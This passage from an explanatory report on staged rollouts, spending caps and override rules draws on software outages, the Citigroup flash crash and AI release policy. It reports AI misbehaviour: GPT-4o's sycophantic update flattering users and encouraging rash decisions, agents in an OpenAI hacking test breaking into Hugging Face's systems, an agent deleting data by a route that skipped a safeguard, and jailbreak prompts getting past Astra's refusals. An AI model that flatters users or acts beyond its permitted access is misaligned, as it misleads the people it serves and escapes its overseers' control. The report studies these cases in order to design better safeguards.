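For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − f)^n has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small f the denominator is close to −f, so the developer needs about 3/f users.

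If a fault affects 1 per cent of users, it has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a release to 300 users (1 − 0.99^300). If it affects 0.01 per cent, that chance falls to 3 per cent, and the developer needs 30,000 users to bring it back to 95 per cent.

| Share of users hit (f) | Users needed for a 95% chance | Chance of seeing it with 1,000 users | People hit in a release to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
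| 10% | 30 | Almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 300 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The rule also works in reverse. If a random 1 per cent of users try the new version and none of them encounters a fault, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that faults in the full release would affect no more than about 300 people, however many users the app has. (If faults would affect 300 people, the chance that a random 1 per cent of users includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.) This is excellent protection against a fault that makes an app close unexpectedly, but 300 people may be too many if the fault empties their bank accounts.

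The developer needs more users than the formula gives, because one crash rarely proves that something is wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of users see a crash on a normal day and the new version raises this to 3 per cent. In a group of 300, that means nine crashes instead of six, a difference that often arises by chance. The developer needs about 2,600 users to catch such an increase 95 per cent of the time while stopping only 5 per cent of harmless releases.

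The first group must also resemble everyone else. Starting with employees and free customers is convenient because a fault there does the company little harm, but their set-ups may be simpler than those of large customers. If a fault occurs only in complicated set-ups, f may be zero in the first group and 20 per cent in the last.

### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults appear only after the rollout has finished. A program that slowly fills up a computer's memory and crashes after three days will set off no alarms during an eight-hour rollout, so every user will have it before the first crash.

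Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a delayed fault on 29 October 2025. Two versions of its control software had together produced incompatible settings. According to Microsoft, the settings did not cause a failure immediately, so they passed all the health checks and spread worldwide through a staged rollout. They also overwrote the "last known good" copy that Azure keeps for undoing changes. A company can protect itself by keeping several older copies and replacing them slowly, but it cannot know in advance how long a fault could take to appear.

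A staged release can also miss a fault that only a later event triggers. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June a policy entry with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the code failed. A larger first group would not have exposed the fault, because f was zero until the policy changed.

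Other faults appear only when many machines change at once. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that was over by 1 October 2026, in which an update to network gateways resumed in several regions. The gateways then sent their management service more requests than it could reliably process. A trial on a few gateways would probably not have produced enough requests to reveal the problem.

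Staged rollouts are therefore strong against faults that are frequent, fast and visible. The CrowdStrike fault was all three.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of the operating system and starts while Windows is still loading, so an error there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent content files that specified which behavior the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) mentions staged release of these files only as a planned improvement, so they apparently went to all machines at once. Customers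 who had chosen to stay a version behind still received them.

The fault had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of content file could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files allowed any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. On 19 July a new file required a specific value. The sensor tried to read the missing item, and Windows crashed.

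CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it also assumed that there were 21 items. The company relied on that check, a test from March and the success of four earlier files of the same type. None of those files had used the 21st item, so their success was no evidence that this one would work.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services, such as airlines.

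Withdrawing the file protected the machines that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed generally could not stay running long enough to download a correction. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each of them in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless their organisation could automate it. CrowdStrike did not report until 29 July, ten days later, that the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its previous level. In the loss inequality, T was 78 minutes, but most of the harm was in R.

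If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of these machines and noticed the crashes before widening the release, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It very likely would have noticed, since a sensor with the new file crashed Windows as soon as the next event of the relevant type occurred. With f that high, a first group of 1,000 machines would have been more than enough, and a trial on CrowdStrike's own Windows machines might have prevented the customer crashes altogether.

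A staged rollout should widen only when enough computers in the first group report that they are working normally. A computer that crashes while starting up cannot report the crash, so a rollout that widened whenever CrowdStrike received no error reports would have continued.

CrowdStrike sent content files quickly because attackers change their methods and customers want protection within minutes. But the file of 19 July was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and an hour's delay would have done very little harm. Since the crash, the company has released content files to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and has let customers decide when and where to install them.

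### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released software in stages but sent changes to configuration (the settings and data files the software uses) to its whole network within seconds. This caused two large outages in the autumn of 2025.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account of the longer outage. Cloudflare's servers use a machine learning model to tell human visitors from bots, and a file lists the traits the model should look at. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. On 18 November, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate entries, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so traits to more than 200.

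That was the most the software allowed. Cloudflare had set the limit partly to stop any one module from using too much memory, but when a file exceeded it, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the old one. Visitors to its customers' websites got error pages. A designer who sets a hard limit also has to decide what the software does when something exceeds it.

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, which made things worse. Every five minutes, all servers received either a good file or a bad one, depending on whether the query had run on a part that had changed. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the staff suspected an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down.

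An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers began to see errors. Staff spent nearly all of the next three hours finding the cause. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. If the file had gone to 1 per cent of the servers first, software could have restored the previous file on them before anyone knew what was wrong with the new one.

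The fault also affected servers with an older version of the software. They showed no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had set up rules to block bots turned away real people. A health measure that counted only error pages would have missed this.

On 5 December, 17 days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its engineers were releasing the protective change in stages when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off.

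They did this through the system that reaches every server in seconds. Turning off the tool triggered an error that had been in the older software for years, and websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes. The alerts worked, and staff declared an incident after three minutes. But the change had reached the whole network after one minute, so even a faster alert could not have reduced the number of customers affected.

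The engineers had followed the standard procedure and used a "killswitch", which quickly disables rules that malfunction. It had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule of this type. An emergency stop is also a change to a running system, so its designers need to test it on everything it might have to stop.

#### The repair programme

After the November outage Cloudflare had promised to release configuration in stages, but it had not finished the work by December. It then gave this priority over everything else and completed the programme in 2026. Cloudflare describes three changes that limit the harm from a bad update:

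- A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with the same health checks and automatic return that the company uses for software.
- A server that cannot read a new file keeps the last one that worked. If it has no such file, each service follows a default that its team has chosen. Bot detection, for example, lets visitors through.
- Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of its services for separate groups of customers. One copy of Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, handles only free customers and gets each update first.

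The right default depends on the service. For a website, admitting a few bots is usually better than turning everyone away, but a payment system that cannot read its spending caps should refuse payments.

Separate copies also help with faults that no release caused. If a strange request from one customer crashes the servers that handle it, customers on another copy are unaffected. Releasing in stages has not made Cloudflare slow. The company started more than 50 releases of Workers in one week, many of them overlapping.

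Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it, but no comparable fault has yet tested this. Cloudflare also writes that configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases", so some do not.

### Why the harmful change took another route

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had a working process for releasing changes in stages, but in each case the harmful change bypassed it. In Google's June 2025 outage, too, code went out region by region but policy data went everywhere at once. At Railway, the 48-hour delay on deletions applied to the website but not to the command that the AI agent used. All of these failures violate the first of the six conditions for a bound, which is that every route to the harm must cross the enforcement point.

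The companies treated programs as dangerous and data as safe, although a program's behavior depends on both. They also released data, which took the fast route, far more often than programs. Cloudflare's bot file changed 288 times a day, while its software changed several times a day. If the software changed five times a day, each new file had to be nearly 60 times less likely than a software change to cause an outage for the two routes to cause outages equally often.

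Anyone who designs or judges a staged rollout should therefore begin by listing everything that can change what a running machine does. This includes program versions, settings, data files, permissions and off switches. For an AI agent, it also includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools and any memory it keeps between tasks. For each item, they should then find the fastest way to change it on every machine at once, including through emergency overrides. In another incident, one such override let a faulty setting past Azure's safeguards.

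### When users like the fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, but the trial did not reveal the fault because those users seemed to like the result. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

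OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company ran its standard tests on the new version and asked experienced staff to try it. It then gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used it. The test results were generally good, though none of the tests measured sycophancy, and users reacted positively. OpenAI released the model on the basis of these results, even though some of the staff had found that it "felt" slightly off.

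The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The detection formula shows why a larger trial would not have helped. If the health measures register only a share q of the cases of the fault, the chance of noticing it falls to 1 − (1 − fq)^n. With f at 20 per cent and 1,000 users, detection is almost certain even if the measures register only one case in ten, but it is impossible with any number of users if they register none. In this case the fault may even have improved the score, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

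OpenAI's early assessment was that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem by weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the model in the trial. When a model has been trained toward higher ratings, good ratings in a trial are weak evidence that the model is good.

Restoring the old version also could not undo what people had done in the meantime, such as quitting a job with the model's encouragement.

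OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a launch even when the metrics are good. The last change probably matters most, because a test for sycophancy will not detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### Staging a model by user and by capability

An update like GPT-4o's goes to everyone within days if nothing seems wrong. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their most capable models much more slowly, because these models can find and exploit security flaws in other people's software.

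Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and chose not to make it generally available, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 partners that received access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 more.

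The next step limited some of the model's abilities to certain users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that everyone could now use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking and against dangerous questions about biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went only to a small group. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, so they differ in what the safeguards block.

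OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the first time the company had given any model this rating. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The model went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security work, and was due to reach paying customers days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but refuses to create exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with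 other approved defenders to follow.

#### What these stages cap

Restricting a model to approved users is a hard limit, because the model runs on the company's servers, which refuse requests from accounts without permission. This caps the number of people who can misuse the model and lets the company revoke their access. Anthropic showed that this works in practice when Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026 under US export controls, then returned for some US organisations after the government approved it.

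The limit is only as effective as the control over who uses the accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced hacking tasks, while a specialised version for approved users complied with 95 per cent. An attacker would therefore gain a lot by stealing an approved account. OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak users, monitors what they do and has required individual users to log in with a physical security key since 1 September.

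A restriction by capability is closer to prevention, because it depends on recognising a dangerous request. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve got past the model. Other software also screens requests and should catch some of these, but nobody can state the maximum harm the rest could do.

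Neither restriction limits h. If one approved user, or a thief with that user's account, finds a flaw in a program that runs on a hundred million computers, all of those computers may be at risk.

A company also learns less from a trouble-free restricted period than from a trouble-free first stage in an ordinary rollout. The formula applies only if the first group resembles everyone else, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose users who are unlikely to attack anyone. If one in 10,000 members of the public would use the model for a crime and almost none of the vetted users would, years without an incident among the vetted users would be weak evidence that a general release is safe.

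The delay also helps defenders. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a head start for them, in which they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a model of similar ability. Each repair, if people install it, reduces the harm that a later release can do.

Releasing a model to one group of users at a time also starts too late to limit harm that the model causes on its own. OpenAI notes that a model can take unauthorised actions during development, before any customer has access. This had already happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An ordinary app is unlikely to harm outsiders while only its developer is using it, but a capable AI agent with a route to the internet can. For such agents, the first stage must be a sealed test environment, and the developer must enforce its limits as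 strictly as those of a public release.

#### Why publishing the weights ends the stages

All these stages depend on the company's servers. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the company. If a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer check who is using the model, screen their requests or cut off their access. In the loss inequality, n becomes the number of people who choose to run a copy, and the developer cannot end T.

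When a developer corrects a published model, people can keep using the old version. After the GPT-4o update, Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator named Roetzer: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." OpenAI could replace the sycophantic model for all its users in about a day, whereas the developer of a published model can only ask users to switch.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers for several months, starting with a few users and then opening it to everyone, and fix problems while it still can. Publication must come last, and the developer should judge it by the most harm the model could do without its safeguards. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses the ability to release in stages, just as it does after publication. Restricting one company's model also becomes much less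 useful once another developer publishes an equally capable one.

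## Setting the limit and deciding who may lift it

Caps, halts, rate limits and staged rollouts all depend on a number, such as $20,000 a day or a 7 per cent fall in prices. A limit set too low keeps stopping harmless activity, while one set too high never stops anything. Someone must also be able to raise the limit for a good reason, and that person can make mistakes. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup clicked past hundreds of warnings and sent $189 billion of unintended sell orders to the bank's trading algorithm.

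### Adding up the cost of a limit

A limit has two costs, which pull in opposite directions:

**yearly cost = needless stops × cost of each stop + faults × harm each fault does below the limit**

Suppose the company whose four AI agents pay its suppliers is choosing one daily cap for all four together. Last year, genuine bills came to more than $10,000 on 40 days, more than $20,000 on 10 days and more than $50,000 on one day. Each needless stop costs about $400 in staff time and late fees. The company has had two faults in four years, or 0.5 a year. Without a cap, a fault could cost $140,000, so the company assumes that every fault runs until it reaches the cap.

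With a $20,000 cap, the stops cost 10 × $400 = $4,000 a year and the faults cost 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, for a total of $14,000. The table gives the total for each cap at three fault rates.

| Daily cap | Cost of needless stops | Total at 0.06 faults a year | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $16,000 | $16,600 | $21,000 | $34,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $5,200 | $14,000 | $40,000 |
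| $50,000 | $400 | $3,400 | $25,400 | $90,400 |

At 0.5 faults a year, the $20,000 cap is the cheapest of the three. But that rate comes from only two faults in four years, which is very little evidence. If faults happen independently and at random times, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 faults a year. The $50,000 cap is cheapest at the low end of that range, and the $10,000 cap is cheapest at the high end.

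The company can still choose sensibly by comparing how much each cap would cost if its estimate were wrong. The $20,000 cap is at most $6,000 a year worse than the best option, while the $10,000 cap could be $13,200 worse and the $50,000 cap $56,400 worse.

Four years without a fault do not justify the loosest cap either, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 faults a year. At that rate, the $50,000 cap costs $37,900 a year, compared with $19,000 for the $20,000 cap.

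A cap that holds limits every loss to the same maximum, so only the number of faults matters. The company does not need to know how bad its worst fault could be, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate.

### Too tight and too loose

A limit can cause needless stops if it measures the wrong thing, even if it is not too tight. The price bands on US shares had this problem at the start of the day, when there are no earlier trades to average. If a share did not trade in the opening auction, the system set the band around the midpoint between the first offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart for a rarely traded share. Suppose a share closed at $20 and opens with an offer to buy at $19 and an offer to sell at $35. The midpoint is $27, and even a band of 20 per cent each way starts at $21.60, so nobody can trade the share at its normal price.

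In 2016 Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price as the reference price. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that trading pauses then fell by more than 75 per cent. They fell most among smaller companies and in the first half hour of trading, where the old reference price was most likely to be wrong, so the amendment was probably the cause. A designer who sees many false alarms should check the measure before raising the limit.

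A limit that is too loose is harder to notice, because it never interferes with anyone's work. In 2016 the SEC brought a case against a broker that had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective" (order summarised in Lofchie, 2016, *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations*). Mistaken trading orders from the firm disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014, sometimes causing small flash crashes. The firm paid a $12.5 million penalty.

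After the first few disruptions, the broker could have rerun the bad orders against its limits and seen that the limits let them through. Anyone can test a limit this way, using records of past errors and of the largest genuine transactions, to see which errors it would have stopped and which genuine transactions it would have blocked needlessly. A limit that would have stopped none of either is too high.

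### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had hard limits, soft limits and staff to watch for problems, but a mistaken order still reached the market. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders worth $444 billion in 349 different shares.

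The trader did check the size, but a data feed had failed and the system had filled in a price of −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 am a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A second window showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked OK.

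| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard limits | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders, but none of these limits applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, which would have blocked this one. London had only a soft limit of $100 million on the total, and because of the missing data, its warning did not show the basket's size.

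Slow trading then prevented a much larger loss. The algorithm was designed to spread its orders over the day, which worked as a rate limit. By the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the basket at 9:10 am, the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had accepted.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5 per cent.

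The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while its staff called colleagues to find out why the market was falling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

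Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it about £27.8 million and the PRA about £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. But much of the harm fell on others. European share prices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the fall wiped out €300 billion at one point. Prices recovered, but investors who sold in those minutes had already taken the loss. A firm that counts only its own losses will set its limits too high.

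Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. The basket limit is still almost 70 times the size of the intended order. Another new rule, which is probably more useful, blocks any order for more than 95 per cent of a share's normal daily trading volume, so the limit adjusts to each share. The FCA found that this rule alone would have stopped every order in the basket.

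### Rules for lifting a limit

Letting staff override a cap can cost more than setting the cap at the wrong amount. Suppose the company with the $20,000 cap lets its staff lift it, and they do so during one fault in four because they think the payments are genuine. Each of those faults costs $140,000, so the average cost per fault rises from $20,000 to $50,000, and the yearly total rises from $14,000 to $29,000.

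To prevent this, the company can start by requiring that someone other than the person who wants the payment decide whether to lift the cap. At Citigroup, the trader who made the mistake also decided whether to ignore the warnings. After an incident in 2018, the firm had already begun to require a senior trading manager's approval for orders with no price limit. An AI agent should be able to ask for a higher limit but have no access to the account that grants it.

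The second person needs to see one number, because a list of 711 warnings makes it easier to miss the one that matters. They also need to compare that number with something other than the screen. The company could require the approver to type in the total from the supplier's invoice. An approver who reads $58 million on a client's request and has to type it next to an order for $444 billion is likely to notice the difference.

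An override should also raise the limit to a stated amount instead of switching it off. If a genuine bill of $35,000 arrives, the approver can raise the day's cap from $20,000 to $55,000. A fault on the same day can then cost up to $55,000, instead of the $140,000 it could cost with the limit off.

Every override needs an end date, after which the old limit returns automatically. Citigroup's change from 5 to 15 per cent may have been reasonable in March 2020. If it had expired after a month, someone would have had to argue for it again to keep it.

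The record of an override should include who asked for it, who approved it, the reason, the old and new amounts, and the time it ended. Someone outside the team should read these records regularly. If approvers grant almost every request and the payments turn out to be genuine, the limit is probably too low, and approvers will soon grant requests without checking them.

Stopping should be easier than lifting a limit. Any employee can reasonably be allowed to halt an agent, since a needless halt costs $400 in the example. The system can also stop by default. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its staff to worrying model activity and automatically pause that activity if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, trading would pause if the responsible team were absent, as it was at Citigroup.

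The 2018 incident also shows what happens when people treat a limit as an obstacle. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, leaving the firm with no position. The exchange refused the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. The second part missed the closing auction, and nobody had noticed that the exchange had also refused the sale. The firm bought 2 million shares at a price its own order had pushed up, and lost $2.7 million. Its internal review concluded that its software should split large trades automatically, and the firm later changed the software to keep orders within the exchanges' size limits. This made rejections less likely, but it also removed a chance for someone to ask whether the order was right.

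#### Practising before an emergency

People sometimes need to bypass normal controls to repair a system, and the controls may be part of what has failed. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock out the engineers who have to fix it. Before its two outages in 2025, only a handful of people had emergency access, and that access covered few tools. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026.

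Such a drill can reveal an expired password or a missing permission in time to correct it. But each backup route is also a way around the normal limits. At Azure, a faulty setting got past the safeguards through an emergency override. Emergency access should therefore expire and leave a record, like any other override. A useful drill would also test whether staff can restore the limits afterwards.

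### Restarting in steps

When a halt ends, the work that piled up can cause a second failure. During Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, the servers in one of its largest regions restarted together and overloaded a database they all needed. Google had to slow the restarts, and recovery there took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. According to Google's report, the servers did not wait a random, increasing time before each retry, which is a standard precaution.

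The time needed to clear a backlog depends on the service's spare capacity. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. If it stops for 30 minutes and every request waits, 2,400 requests pile up. New requests still take up 80 of the 100 each minute, so the service can clear only 20 from the backlog and needs two hours to finish. With a capacity of 85, it would need eight hours. An operator with little spare capacity should discard requests that nobody needs any more, such as a request for a page that the visitor has stopped waiting for.

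For AI agents, the larger danger is that the fault is still there. If the four payment agents restart with full token buckets, each can send ten payments of $500 at once, so every failed restart can cost another $20,000. If the buckets start empty, each agent can send only two payments a minute. Restarting one agent first reduces the loss further. If its bucket starts empty, it will have sent four payments, worth $2,000, after two minutes, and staff can check all of them before they restart the other three.

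The payments held during the halt need checking too. The fault that caused the halt may have produced some of them, and approving the whole queue with one click would undo the benefit of stopping.

### When a company limits itself

In these examples, the people who set a limit usually lose something by stopping, so they have a reason to loosen it. This matters most when a company promises to stop its main business. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and changed it in February 2026.

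Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Its central commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. A later version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

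Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
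- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards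 for more capable models, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone.

The reasoning behind this is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

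The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He regards the new policy as a plan that rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

The ambiguity is a serious problem, because a halt needs a trigger that people can measure. That is a reason to find a better trigger, as the exchanges did with Amendment 10, but not necessarily to drop the halt. The competition argument is stronger for misuse, because one company's pause may do little to prevent it if a rival offers an equally dangerous model. The pause still prevents harm that the company's own model would cause by itself, for example by breaking out of a test.

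The critics are right that the new policy is not a limit. The old one wasn't much of a limit either, because the company it was meant to restrain could and did rewrite it.

#### Who can change the limit

Limits that exchanges and regulators enforce differ in how much they leave to the firm.

| Limit | Who chooses the amount | What happens at the limit | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price bands on US shares | The exchanges, with SEC approval | Every market refuses the trade | The exchanges, with SEC approval |
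| The €20 million order limit | The exchange | The exchange refuses the order | The exchange |
| A US broker's own order limits | The broker | The broker's software should refuse the order | The broker, which the SEC can fine |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic | Its chief executive and a responsible officer usually decide | Anthropic's board |

A price band that applies on every exchange solves the problem of competition, because nobody gains by ignoring it. A trader also cannot lift it, however urgent the trade seems. A legal duty to have limits is weaker if the firm chooses the amounts. The broker in the 2016 case had limits on paper, as did Knight Capital. Supervision does not fully solve this, as the PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup about weak trading controls in the four years before the mistaken order.

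Anthropic's policy involves people other than management. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing risks that competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the risk report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticism but cannot stop a model.

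In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punish a short delay. Anthropic itself will decide when to start training.

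Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He rejects a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes a law that would require testing and limit how fast AI systems may be used to build better ones. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but doubts that tests and audits will have any effect unless somebody can act on the results.

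The plan's waiting period would be easy to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The law would still have to define "much more powerful" and give someone outside the company access to its records. But once the period has begun, an inspector only has to count the days, which is far easier than judging whether an argument for safety is strong enough.

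## How harm gets past a limit

An engineered limit has no effect on activity that never reaches it, even if the cap is well chosen and the rules for lifting it are strict. A legal waiting period has the same weakness, since it binds only the companies that the law covers. Activity can escape a cap by moving to a place without one, arriving in many small pieces, or coming from a system that can interfere with the cap. These failures break the conditions of passage, aggregation and independence, respectively. In each case the limit itself may work perfectly, so testing it does not reveal the problem.

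### Markets without a halt

Harm can get past a limit that covers only some of the routes it can take. On 6 May 2010, sell orders moved from the New York Stock Exchange, which had slowed trading, to venues that had not. In later software outages, configuration files bypassed the staged rollout. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that this market has no automatic trading halts.

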